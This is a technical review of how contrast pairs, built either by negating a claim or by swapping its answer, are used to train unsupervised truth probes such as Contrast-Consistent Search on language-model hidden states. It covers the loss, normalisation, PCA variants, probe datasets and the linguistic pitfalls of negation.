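# Negated statements and altered answers as contrast pairs for finding truth in language models

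## Contrast pairs and the probes trained on them

A contrast pair is two texts built from one question or claim so that, if the construction works, exactly one of them is true. "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" are one such pair. Since 2022, researchers have used contrast pairs to look for a signal of truth inside language models. They run both texts through a model, compare the resulting internal states, and search for a feature that takes opposite values on the two, without needing labels for which text is true.

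A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its layers computes a vector for every token, often several thousand numbers long. This vector is called the token's hidden state, or activation. The hidden state at the end of "Are cats mammals? Yes" reflects both the question and the answer, so it may carry information about whether the answer is right. To find out, researchers train a probe, a small and usually linear classifier that takes hidden states as input, while the model stays fixed. A linear probe can succeed only if the space of hidden states has a truth direction, along which true and false statements separate.

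Contrast pairs come in two main forms. A negation pair consists of a claim and its negation ("Cats are mammals", "Cats are not mammals"). An answer-swap pair consists of one question or sentence frame completed with two different answers. The example above is an answer-swap pair, but it also works as a negation pair because "Yes" and "No" negate each other.

### Why do without labels

A supervised probe trained on statements that people have marked true or false learns whatever the labels express, including the labellers' mistakes. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) started from a related worry that a model trained to imitate human text may reproduce human errors, and that a model trained to produce text people rate highly may produce errors the raters cannot detect. Human labels cannot solve this problem on questions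 too hard for people to judge.

Researchers are still pursuing this aim. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) give tasks beyond human capability as the reason for label-free methods, though none of the techniques they tested held up reliably under their stress tests. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues describe a label-free training algorithm, which is a different kind of method from the probes described here. They report that it is competitive with training on human labels for common misconceptions, mathematics and judgements of helpfulness.

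Burns and colleagues relied on logic instead of labels. The answer to a clear-cut question cannot be both "Yes" and "No", so the probabilities of the two answers should sum to one. Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to behave this way. They noted that the approach assumes the model can evaluate the truth of the input and actually does so while processing it, and they acknowledged that it is unclear when these conditions hold.

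### The loss, term by term

Contrast-Consistent Search, or CCS, is the method that Burns and colleagues built on this rule. For each question they write x⁺ for the text that ends in "Yes" and x⁻ for the text that ends in "No", and they take the hidden state φ(x) of the last token of each. The probe converts a hidden state into a number between 0 and 1:

p(x) = σ(θ·φ̃(x) + b)

Here θ is a vector of weights, b is a single number, and σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The tilde marks a normalisation step, explained below. Training adjusts only θ and b, so as to minimise the following quantity, averaged over all pairs:

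L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is the consistency loss. It is zero when the two probabilities sum to one, and it grows with the square of the discrepancy. The second term is the confidence loss, which is zero when at least one of the two probabilities is zero. Burns and colleagues also read it as a logical rule, the law of excluded middle, under which every statement is either true or false. A few assignments show how the terms interact:

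| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row is a trivial solution, meaning one that gives a low loss but carries no information about truth. A probe that outputs 0.5 for every text satisfies the consistency term perfectly, and only the confidence term penalises it. The confidence term alone is also insufficient, because a probe that outputs 0 for every text satisfies it. With both terms, the best constant probe outputs 0.4 and has a loss of 0.2, so a probe that distinguishes the two texts can reach a much lower loss.

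However, telling the two texts apart requires no knowledge of cats. The rule "output 1 if the text ends in Yes and 0 if it ends in No" puts every pair in the fourth row of the table, where the loss is exactly zero. The rule amounts to answering "Yes" to every question, so it is right half the time on a set with equally many "Yes" and "No" answers. A linear probe could find it easily, because the last token differs between the two texts in the same way in every pair, which makes the hidden states form two clusters.

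### Normalisation

Burns and colleagues tried to remove this second trivial solution before training. They computed the mean μ⁺ of all the hidden states from texts ending in "Yes", the mean μ⁻ of all those from texts ending in "No", and subtracted each mean from its own group:

φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺ and φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

When their prompts came in several wordings, they did this separately for each wording. They also rescaled the vectors, but considered this less essential. In *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) describe the step as removing the most salient difference between the members of a pair, and change it to normalise within clusters.

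For a linear probe, the subtraction works against the rule by giving both groups mean zero. For any θ, the averages of θ·φ̃(x⁺) and θ·φ̃(x⁻) over the training set are then both zero, so no direction can give high scores to all the "Yes" texts and low scores to all the "No" texts.

An idealised model shows what ought to remain. Suppose that the hidden states of pair i are sums of separate contributions:

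φ(xᵢ⁺) = cᵢ + y + sᵢt and φ(xᵢ⁻) = cᵢ + n − sᵢt

The vector cᵢ stands for the content of the question, y and n for the two endings, and t for the truth direction. The sign sᵢ is 1 if "Yes" is correct and −1 if "No" is. Subtracting the group means removes y and n, and the difference between the two members of a pair becomes 2(sᵢ − s̄)t, where s̄ is the average of the sᵢ. If the correct answers are evenly split, s̄ is zero and the difference points along t or against it. If "Yes" is correct for every question, sᵢ − s̄ is zero for every pair, and normalisation removes the truth signal along with the endings.

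Real data sets without labels can easily be lopsided, since nobody can balance what nobody has labelled. Canavan and colleagues tested the effect on solutions to grade-school mathematics problems with the model Llama 3.1 8B. When every solution in the training set was correct, CCS did significantly worse than on a balanced set, as the idealised model predicts. When every solution was incorrect, it did about as well or better, which the same reasoning cannot explain and which Canavan and colleagues call surprising. Models evidently do not encode truth and endings as neatly separate terms. A second test asked for a ranking of safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones, after training on sets in which 99% or all of the sequences were safe. No label-free method reached an AUROC above 0.75 there. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true item scores above a randomly chosen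 false one, so that guessing gives 0.5.)

### Reading off an answer, and the missing sign

The trained probe gives two estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes", p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). Burns and colleagues averaged them and compared the result with 0.5. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) keeps this average, arguing that it reduces bias from asymmetric phrasing.

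The comparison simplifies. The average exceeds 0.5 exactly when p(x⁺) exceeds p(x⁻), and because the sigmoid always increases, that happens exactly when

θ·(φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻)) > 0

The constant b has dropped out, and so has everything that the two hidden states share. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* that CCS therefore depends only on the displacement from one member of a pair to the other. True and false texts need not lie on opposite sides of a boundary, and on one data set they showed that the texts did not. They also advised against treating the probe's outputs as probabilities. On BoolQ, a set of yes-no questions, the probe gave more confident outputs when trained on UnifiedQA's encoder than on its decoder, yet its accuracy was 52.3% on the encoder and 97.8% on the decoder.

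The loss can at best sort texts into two groups, without determining which group is the true one. In the table above, the assignments (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same loss, so a probe that gives every true text a 1 and every false text a 0 does no better than one that does the reverse. In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues took whichever reading gave the higher accuracy on the test set, which requires labels, though only to choose between two options. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) call this step truth-disambiguation in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. Canavan and colleagues still made a similar choice, picking the orientation with the higher AUROC.

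Burns and colleagues sketched a way to work out which group holds the true statements without using labels. If two statements fall into different groups, one is true and the other false. Their conjunction ("A and B") must then be false and their disjunction ("A or B") true, so the group containing the conjunction is the false one. They said this was possible in principle, and it requires a model that handles "and" and "or" correctly.

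Because a probe's sign is chosen to give the higher accuracy, even a useless probe cannot score below 50% on the data used to choose the sign. Accuracies in this literature therefore need to be compared with those of randomly chosen directions as well as with 50%.

### Principal components of the differences

Burns and colleagues also tried working directly with the differences within pairs, a method they called Contrastive Representation Clustering (CRC). In the simpler version, CRC-TPC, they computed φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻) for every pair and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. They projected each difference onto this top principal component and assigned positive values to one answer and negative values to the other. The method uses no probabilities and no explicit rule of logic.

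The logic is there nonetheless, as a short calculation shows. Fix a direction w of length one, and let A = w·φ̃(x⁺) and B = w·φ̃(x⁻) be the scores that the two members of a pair receive along it. CRC-TPC chooses w to maximise the variance of A − B. Normalisation has made the averages of A and B zero, so this variance is the average of (A − B)². Multiplying out gives the average of A², plus the average of B², minus twice the average of AB, which is to say

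Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The first two terms are large when scores lie far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term is large when one member of a pair tends to score high where the other scores low, because the covariance is then negative. This corresponds to consistency. The total is 4Var(A) if B always equals −A, and zero if B always equals A. Plain PCA on the differences therefore favours confidence and consistency, the same properties that CCS expresses as a loss.

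It weighs them differently, though, and sheer spread can win. Take a direction in which each member's score has variance 1 and the two members are exact opposites, for a total of 4. Another direction with variance 3 and no relation at all between the members totals 6, and CRC-TPC would choose it. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, who credit the breakdown of the variance to Belrose and colleagues, found failures that fit this description. They trained probes on Llama-2-7b, using either the hidden state of the answer itself or that of the full stop after it. On the answer token CRC-TPC kept pace with CCS on most data sets. On the full stop it fell to near chance for three of the nine:

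| Data set | CCS (median) | CRC-TPC | Covariance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 92% | 56% | 93% |
| Cities | 98% | 51% | 99% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 53% | 93% |

The truth signal was still present in the second principal component, which classified 97% of the statements about cities and 92% of the Amazon reviews correctly, but PCA had ranked another direction above it. The last column gives the accuracy of Schouten and Bloem's proposed remedy, which subtracts the variance of the individual members from the variance of the differences. In the formula above, this removes Var(A) and Var(B) and leaves only −2Cov(A, B).

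Schouten and Bloem trained CCS probes with each term of the loss separately, and the results weaken the method's original rationale. On five data sets where CCS worked well, the confidence term alone gave accuracies between 81% and 100%, while the consistency term alone gave between 60% and 70%. Changes designed to stop the consistency-only probes from collapsing into the trivial solution of 0.5 for everything did not restore the accuracy. They conclude that the confidence term also steers the probe towards directions with high variance. Without it, a probe can satisfy consistency by settling on a direction along which the hidden states hardly vary, where the two scores cancel because both are close to zero.

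### The results of 2022

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten data sets, including film reviews, news topics, causal reasoning and yes-no questions. They drew 1,000 examples from each set (500 from the smallest), balanced the labels so that both answers were correct equally often, and worded each task in about nine ways. One model, T0, had been trained on nine of the ten data sets, so they left it out of the averages.

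The main baseline was zero-shot prompting, which takes the answer to which the model assigns the higher probability. Because models often favour one answer regardless of the question, Burns and colleagues calibrated this baseline by shifting the threshold until the predictions were split evenly between the two answers. The supervised probe, trained on the correct labels, served as an upper bound.

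| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | CRC-TPC | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 65.7% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 77.0% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 60.8% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 68.3% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 78.8% | 89.8% |
| Mean | 67.2% | 71.2% | 70.1% | 83.7% |

CCS beat the calibrated baseline by four points on average without using any labels in training, and its accuracy varied about half as much from one wording to another. More than half of the total gain came from T5, and the average gain on the other four models was just under two points. CCS still fell 12.5 points short of the supervised ceiling, about three times its gain over the baseline.

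Two further experiments bear on whether the probe had found something like truth. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% on other data sets, so it had not just learned which answer tends to be correct in one of them. Burns and colleagues also put a series of absurd answers before each question, such as the claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. For UnifiedQA, this lowered zero-shot accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS scored 83.8%, slightly above its usual accuracy. This second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a prefix with correct answers had much the same effect. The drop in zero-shot accuracy may have come from the unfamiliar prompt rather than the false answers in it.

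These models are now old and small, so the numbers are a dated measure of what can be read from a language model. They are still informative about the method, because later work has largely kept the same pairs, loss and normalisation.

### How much the pairs contribute

The 2022 paper's own comparisons indicate that most of the accuracy of CCS comes from how the contrast pairs are constructed, rather than from the new loss that readers often credited. CRC-TPC reached 70.1%, and a second variant, which looks for a direction along which the differences fall into two tight clusters, reached 70.2%. Both figures are more than 98% of the accuracy of CCS, so once the pairs exist, a textbook technique does nearly as well as the purpose-built loss.

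Fry and colleagues independently conclude that the paired data, rather than the particular loss, drive the success of CCS. Across five data sets and three models, one of which they probed in two places, PCA on the differences averaged 73.1% accuracy and CCS 71.1%. The two methods found quite different directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17 (1 means identical), whereas repeated runs of CCS had a similarity of 0.78 with each other. Even random directions, which require no training, averaged 63.9% and reached 80.7% on film reviews with DeBERTa. Farquhar and colleagues likewise judge that the consistency loss used in CCS may matter little.

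The failures on the full stop limit this argument, because there the choice between CCS and PCA determined whether the probe worked. The decomposition of the variance also shows that PCA makes logical assumptions of its own, so it can't serve as an assumption-free baseline for CCS. Still, both methods take the opposition between true and false from the contrast pairs, and they can detect truth only because someone wrote two texts and made one of them false.

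Any other change the writer made between the two texts also enters the difference. In the idealised model, suppose the second text also differs from the first in some respect u, such as tone, by an amount rᵢ that varies from pair to pair. The normalised difference is then 2(sᵢ − s̄)t + (rᵢ − r̄)u. Normalisation has removed only the part of u common to all pairs, and the calculation doesn't distinguish t, the truth, from u, a by-product. CRC-TPC will favour whichever varies more. CCS isn't guaranteed to find t either, since Farquhar and colleagues prove that arbitrary features can also satisfy its loss. Whether such a probe finds truth therefore depends heavily on how the opposite text was written, and in particular on whether its writer negated the claim or changed the answer.

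## Building the opposite by negating the claim

The CCS loss is right for a pair only if the two texts are contradictories, meaning that exactly one of them is true. Negating a claim guarantees this in logic, but not always in ordinary English. Many sentences that sound like opposites are only contraries, which cannot both be true but can both be false. For example, "The soup is hot" and "The soup is cold" are both false if the soup is lukewarm. An accurate probe would then give both texts a low probability, and the loss would penalize it. In a few pairs, both texts are true, as with "Some swans are white" and "Some swans are not white."

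Tan and Blanco (2026), in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, quote a linguistic definition of negation as relating an expression to another whose meaning is "in some way opposed" to it. Contraries fit that definition as well as contradictories do, so anyone building contrast pairs needs a stricter test. One stricter test is to look for a situation in which both sentences are false or both are true. If such a situation exists, the pair is unsafe.

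### Five recipes applied to one claim

Take the claim "The tenant is happy with the repairs".

| Recipe | Result | Can both be false? |
|---|---|---|
| Insert "not" | The tenant is not happy with the repairs | No, read literally |
| Put a negating clause in front | It is not the case that the tenant is happy with the repairs | No |
| Add a negative prefix | The tenant is unhappy with the repairs | Yes, if she is indifferent |
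| Use an antonym | The tenant is furious about the repairs | Yes, if she is indifferent or mildly annoyed |
| Ask a language model to rewrite it | The tenant has complained about the repairs | Yes, and both can be true |

Inserting "not" is the smallest edit, and for a short sentence about a single subject it normally gives the contradictory. But many people take "not happy" to mean "displeased", which is a contrary of "happy". A model trained on everyday text may represent the sentence that way too, and the pair would then be contraries in the model's representation even though the sentences are logically contradictory.

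Any statement can be negated by putting "It is not the case that" in front of it, without having to find the right verb. This also adds six stilted words to one member of the pair. Starting the other member with "It is the case that" would reduce the difference to a single word, but it would make both sentences odd.

Adding a negative prefix turns some adjectives into their contradictories, but not others. An argument that is not valid is invalid, and two numbers that are not equal are unequal, but a person can be neither happy nor unhappy, or neither kind nor unkind. Many claims, such as "Paris is in France", contain no word that could take a prefix. Spelling also doesn't reliably show whether a word is negated. Tan and Blanco point out that "a-" negates in "atypical" but not in "attention". Their corpus contains 167 negative words formed with prefixes or suffixes, and the most common, "unable",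 accounts for only 10% of the cases of that type, while "not" accounts for 42% of the cases with a separate negative word. A set of pairs built with prefixes would therefore mix many different words with slightly different meanings.

Antonyms can also produce either contraries or contradictories. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built one set of sentences of the form "x is larger than y" and another of the form "x is smaller than y". The two forms are contraries in general, because both are false when x equals y. Marks and Tegmark left out ties, so the two forms are contradictories in their data. They used the numbers from fifty-one to ninety-nine, excluding multiples of ten, which gives 45 numbers and 45 × 44 = 1,980 ordered pairs in each set.

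A language model can rewrite a sentence of any form to negate it, and the rewrite usually reads naturally, but it may not deny exactly what the original asserts. *Can large language models generate salient negative statements?* (2023) found that negative statements written by the language models it tested were true 18% less often than those from the best earlier method. Those models are long out of date, and writing a negative statement about a subject is a different task from negating a given claim, so this finding is mainly a reason to check rewrites rather than to avoid them.

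### Claims that are hard to negate

"All swans are white" is false because some swans are black. Inserting "not" gives "All swans are not white", which can mean either that not every swan is white or that every swan is some other colour. The first meaning is true and is the contradictory of the original. The second is false, like the original. "No swans are white" has only the second meaning, so it is a contrary. The safe version is "Not all swans are white", which puts the negation before the quantifier, the word that indicates how many.

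In *Not another Negation Benchmark*, Truong, Cohn and colleagues (2022) built a test around ambiguities of this kind. They took sentences in which the negation applies to only part of a clause, made minimal edits to reflect the possible interpretations, and asked models whether each edited sentence followed from the original. The language models of the time did worse on it than on existing negation benchmarks.

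Quantifiers are one case of a wider problem with scope, the part of a sentence that a negation applies to. If registration is optional, "Visitors must register" and "Visitors must not register" are both false, and the contradictory is "Visitors do not have to register". "The minister did not resign because of the scandal" can mean that she stayed because of the scandal, or that she resigned for another reason. *Thunder-NUBench* (Lee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for negation in whole sentences, therefore distinguishes standard negation from local negation. It also treats "contradiction" as a separate category. In much research on inference between sentences, that label covers any two sentences that cannot be true together, including contraries, so a pair labelled as a contradiction is not necessarily a valid contrast pair.

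A generic describes a kind and can be true despite exceptions. Most people accept "Birds fly" despite penguins and reject "Birds do not fly", so this pair seems to work. But someone who reads "Birds fly" as a claim about all birds will call it false and accept "It is not the case that birds fly", which reverses both labels. Other generics fail on any reading, because neither "Books are paperbacks" nor "Books are not paperbacks" seems true.

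When a predicate is vague, even a correctly formed negation can produce a pair in which neither sentence is clearly true. For example, a man of 178 centimetres may be neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. Giving each sentence a probability of 0.5 would be sensible, but the confidence term penalises it.

Negating a sentence doesn't change what it presupposes. "Lena has stopped smoking" and "Lena has not stopped smoking" both presuppose that Lena used to smoke, and if she never did, most listeners will reject both. Putting "It is not the case that" in front of the first sentence makes it easier to hear the negation as true (she can't have stopped, because she never started), though it doesn't force that reading.

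A claim with two clauses needs a negation that covers both. "Oxygen is a metal and iron is a gas" is false, and negating only the second clause gives another false claim, "Oxygen is a metal and iron is not a gas", because oxygen is not a metal. The correct negation is that at least one of the two clauses is false. Putting "It is not the case that" in front is ambiguous, because a reader may apply it to the first clause alone. Marks and Tegmark joined pairs of claims with the template "It is the case both that … and that …", and changing its opening to "It is not the case both that" would negate the whole claim.

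### True and false sentences with negated twins

Researchers training probes have mostly avoided these difficulties by choosing claims that can be safely negated by inserting "not". Marks and Tegmark's main set uses the template "The city of … is in …". They took cities of more than 500,000 people, dropped city-states and cities that share a name, and wrote one true and one false sentence for each, for a total of 1,496 sentences. They drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true sentences, so that a sentence ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than any other. The negated set uses the template "The city of … is not in …". Negation reverses the truth of every sentence, so this set is as balanced as the original.

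For a second topic they used "The Spanish word … means …", with half the words translated correctly and half at random. Marks, who speaks Spanish, deleted words with several good translations or some other ambiguity, which left 354 sentences. The negated template is "The Spanish word … does not mean …", so negation adds "does" as well as "not" and changes "means" to "mean".

An older collection by Azaria and Mitchell contained 6,084 sentences on six topics, such as animals, companies and scientific facts, but few of the sentences were negated. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) negated some of the sentences about facts and companies, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They chose negation because, in formal theories of belief, anyone with a degree of belief in a claim also has one in its negation, so a method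 for measuring a model's beliefs should work on both.

In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) assembled the fullest version, with 3,167 affirmative sentences on six topics and a negated set for each topic. They took the negated cities and translations sets from Marks and Tegmark and the negated facts set from Levinstein and Herrmann, and made the other three themselves. They use "polarity" to mean whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. They also machine-translated the first 50 sentences of each set and their negations into German, and Bürger, a native speaker, checked the translations. Later studies, including *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) on truthfulness in compressed models, have reused the English sets.

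All the datasets except the facts set follow a fixed template, and Bürger and colleagues describe their statements as simple, uncontroversial and unambiguous. Such sentences have only one clause, no quantifiers and few borderline cases, so the statements and their negations are very probably contradictories. The results therefore show how probes handle sentences like "Indium does not have the symbol As", but provide little evidence about negation in disputed claims.

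Larger collections cover more forms of negation. In *This is not a Dataset*, García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues semi-automatically generated about 400,000 true and false sentences about common-sense knowledge. About two thirds of them contain negation.

### Negations edited by people

Paid workers can edit sentences that no template would fit. For *CONDAQA* (2022), a reading comprehension dataset, workers wrote questions about the implications of a negated statement in a paragraph. They then edited the paragraph in three ways, by paraphrasing the negated statement, changing the scope of the negation, or reversing it. The dataset contains 14,182 question-answer pairs with over 200 different expressions of negation.

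Only the reversal is meant to produce an opposite. The paraphrase is a control that changes the words but keeps the meaning, so a method that responds to it as strongly as to the reversal is picking up on wording. The edited statement doesn't need to be the exact logical negation of the original, because the dataset has a separate answer for each version of the paragraph. CCS has no such answers, so it depends entirely on how the pair is constructed.

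NevIR, a later benchmark for document search, draws on these edited paragraphs. Each item has two queries and two documents, and Tan and Blanco describe the task as scoring the relevant document higher for each query. The two documents differ in little besides the negation, so a search system that ignores it can barely tell them apart.

### Four forms of negation and three checks

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (October 2026) give the most detailed account of checking in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* They negated questions from six existing benchmarks with "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means". For example, "What is the capital of India?" became "What is not the capital of India?" and "What isn't the capital of India?"

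These are not yet contrast pairs, because a negated question has many correct answers. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) describes an older set with the same problem, LAMA-Neg, which turns "Einstein was born in …" into "Einstein was not born in …". Any place other than his birthplace correctly completes the negated version. Filling both versions with the same answer produces a contrast pair, such as "New Delhi is the capital of India" and "New Delhi is not the capital of India".

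Yoon and colleagues used a grammatical parser to find the question's main verb, so that they would not negate a relative clause describing the subject instead. If there was an auxiliary verb, they put "not" beside it. Otherwise, they added "do not", "does not" or "did not". Where necessary, they also changed the original question so that the two versions differed by one word. For example, "Who influenced …?" became "Who did influence …?" to match "Who did not influence …?"

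A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, judged all 126,756 negated questions on three criteria:

| Criterion | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| The question is grammatical | 0.97% |
| The negation has one clear interpretation | 5.07% |
| The negation covers the whole original proposition | 16.90% |
| Fails at least one | 17.13% |

Removing the failures left 105,048 questions. "Never" accounted for 84% of the failures of scope, because it adds a claim about time. If each of the four forms made up a quarter of the questions, as the construction implies, about 57% of the questions with "never" failed on scope, compared with less than 4% of the others. "Never" would also prevent a pair of statements from being true opposites. If a museum opens only at weekends, "The museum is open" and "The museum is never open" are both false on a Monday.

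Three authors checked 240 questions by hand. All three agreed on grammar and clarity in over 98% of cases, but on scope (whether the negation covers the whole claim) in only 77%. The language model agreed with the human majority on scope in 85% of cases, and its agreement with the majority across all three criteria had a Cohen's kappa of 0.33. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect, and tends to be low when nearly all items pass.) Yoon and colleagues consider the model's judgements too strict, especially about "never", so the filter probably discarded some good questions. The authors' disagreement is more informative, because it shows that people can differ about scope even in short factual questions.

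### A prefix and "not" on the same content

Two negations with the same logical meaning can have very different effects on a model. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (July 2026), Hasan, Greff and Grissom tested 29 models on reasoning with words such as "probably", "might" and "must". In a typical prompt, the model is told that Savir must be at the party and asked whether it is correct that he will probably be there.

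To negate the question, Hasan and colleagues wrote either "Is it incorrect that …?" or "Is it not correct that …?", and likewise "invalid" or "not valid". Both pairs of words are contradictory to the affirmative adjective, so the content and the expected answer stay the same. Each model answered 2,400 questions in each style. Average accuracy was 52.3% with the prefix and 33.6% with "not". The prefix did better in 25 of the 29 models, and some of the strongest had the largest gaps:

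| Model | Accuracy, prefix | Accuracy, "not" | "Yes" answers, prefix | "Yes" answers, "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 77.6% | 13.7% | 9.9% | 75.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 17.5% | 23.5% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1% | 20.8% | 10.0% | 66.4% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 66.6% | 26.3% | 37.2% | 51.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.7% | 59.1% | 31.1% | 17.1% |

Accuracy far below 50% on a yes-no question indicates that the models were answering a different question. The share of "Yes" answers suggests that they read "Is it not correct that he will be there?" as an invitation to agree, which it often is in English, much like "Isn't it correct that …?". A model that reads it this way will say "Yes" when the inference is valid, but the benchmark counts "No" as correct. Hasan and colleagues raise this ambiguity. If the models did read the question this way, part of the gap comes from its wording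 rather than from a fault in the models.

The ambiguity doesn't explain all the results. "Does it not follow that …?" had an accuracy of only 29.2%, as the explanation predicts. But "Is it not probable that …?" can also sound like an invitation to agree, and it reached 56.5%, close to the 56.0% for "Is it incorrect that …?" Hasan and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, so the figures describe immediate answers. That limits what they show about a model's best performance, but immediate answers are close to what a probe works with, since it reads hidden states from a single pass through the text.

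For contrast pairs built from questions, "false" or "incorrect" is therefore safer than "not correct". This applies less directly to statements, because "It is not correct that Savir will be there" doesn't lead anyone to agree.

### Differences that remain in a perfect pair

Even a correct negation changes more than the truth value. It lengthens the sentence, by one word in "is not in", two in "does not mean" and six in "It is not the case that". Negated sentences are also less common than affirmative ones. Tan and Blanco cite estimates that negation occurs in 28% of sentences in books, 27% in conversation, 13% in biomedical papers and about 9% in Wikipedia.

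Negated sentences also usually appear where someone might have expected the opposite. In Tan and Blanco's example, saying that John "wasn't famous" before he appeared on television implies that he became famous afterwards. Tan and Blanco trained a simple linear classifier on about 6,000 examples to predict from one sentence whether the next would contain a negation, and it did better than chance. For example, a sentence about a gate locked from the outside could naturally be followed by one saying that someone did not manage to open it. "The city of Baghdad is not in China" is true, but few writers would have a reason to say it unprompted.

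Normalisation removes the average effect of adding "not", but the effect varies from claim to claim, especially when a set mixes several ways of negating. Using one way per set, or normalising each separately, removes some of that variation. Neither step can restore the usual tendency for true sentences to be more probable. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between the truth of each sentence and the log-probability that Llama-2-70B assigned to it. The correlation was 0.85 for affirmative sentences about cities and 0.95 for those about Spanish translations, but −0.63 and −0.89 for the negated versions. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model gave France a higher probability than any other country.

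## Building the opposite by changing the answer

An answer-swap pair doesn't need the word "not", so both texts can be affirmative and equally natural. However, both answers may be wrong, whereas either a claim or its negation must be true.

### From one changed word to a rewritten answer

The smallest change is to swap the one-word answer that follows a yes-no question. Canavan and colleagues put every task into this form for their probes by appending a positive or negative token to a prompt such as "Is [claim] true?". The two texts are identical up to that token, and if the question is clear-cut, exactly one answer is correct.

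Other tasks use different labels. For reviews, Burns and colleagues asked whether the sentiment was positive or negative and ended one text with "positive" and the other with "negative". These labels are contraries, since a review can be mixed, but the two review sets they used have no third label. The label doesn't have to come last. In a side experiment with the model DeBERTa, they put it in an opening line that described the sentiment of the review to follow, so both texts ended with the same words. CCS still reached 93.7% from the hidden state of the last token, about the same as with the label at the end, so the probe had evidently not relied on the label's own token.

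A multiple-choice question offers a rival option. For news topics, Burns and colleagues named two topics in the question and ended the texts with "choice 1" and "choice 2". Every pair then has the same two endings, which normalisation can subtract just as it subtracts "Yes" and "No". In some of their other data sets the answers are whole sentences that differ from pair to pair. Suppose that the two answers to question i contribute vectors aᵢ and bᵢ to the hidden states. In the idealised model introduced earlier, the normalised difference becomes

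2(sᵢ − s̄)t + (aᵢ − bᵢ) − (ā − b̄)

Only the average answers, ā and b̄, drop out, so any other difference between the two particular answers remains alongside the truth term.

An entity swap changes a name within a statement, as in "Paris is in Germany". Marks and Tegmark made their false sentences about cities this way, although for CCS they paired each sentence with its negation. In their visualisations, when they used the hidden state of the last word rather than the full stop, the largest components sometimes reflected the word itself, and statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true. Swapping the subject avoids this because the ending stays the same. In another experiment, they replaced "Chicago" with "Toronto" in "The city of Chicago is in Canada", which makes the sentence true.

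When the answers are worked solutions, the two texts in a pair can differ in almost everything after the question. Canavan and colleagues took language models' solutions to school mathematics problems and filtered them so that each problem had one correct and one incorrect solution. But they formed the probe's pairs by appending "Yes" or "No" to a prompt. The incorrect solutions balanced the data set rather than serving as the opposite texts.

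A language model can also write a false answer on request. This gives the least control, because the length, tone and level of detail are left to the model, and the answer may be true by accident. Model-written claims therefore need careful checking. For one of their test sets, Marks and Tegmark took statements by a GPT-3 model that people had labelled true, false or neither, and kept only those on which the labellers agreed. The set still included "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable", labelled true, although the answer depends on whether "vegetable" is used in its botanical or culinary sense.

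### When both answers are wrong

"Paris is in Germany" and "Paris is in Spain" are mutually exclusive, but both are false. Burns and colleagues state in a footnote that their method requires only two mutually exclusive answers. However, the loss also requires one of the answers to be right, because otherwise the two probabilities should not sum to one.

| Probe's outputs | Loss | If both answers are false | If both answers are true |
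|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | Correct | Two errors |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | Hedge | Hedge |
| (1, 0) | 0 | One confident error | One confident error |
| (1, 1) | 2 | Two errors | Correct |

When both answers are false, the correct output (0, 0) satisfies the confidence term, but its probabilities sum to 0 instead of the required 1, so the loss is 1. Hedging with (0.5, 0.5) gives a loss of 0.25, and confidently calling one answer true and the other false gives a loss of 0. When both answers are true, the correct output (1, 1) violates both terms and gives a loss of 2, the highest possible.

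A few such pairs do little harm. If a fraction f of the pairs have two false answers and the rest are sound, a probe that is right about every text has an average loss of f. The best constant probe, which ignores its input, has a loss of 0.2 on any data. The perfect probe therefore scores worse than the constant one when more than one pair in five has two false answers. If the flawed pairs have two true answers instead, the threshold is one pair in ten.

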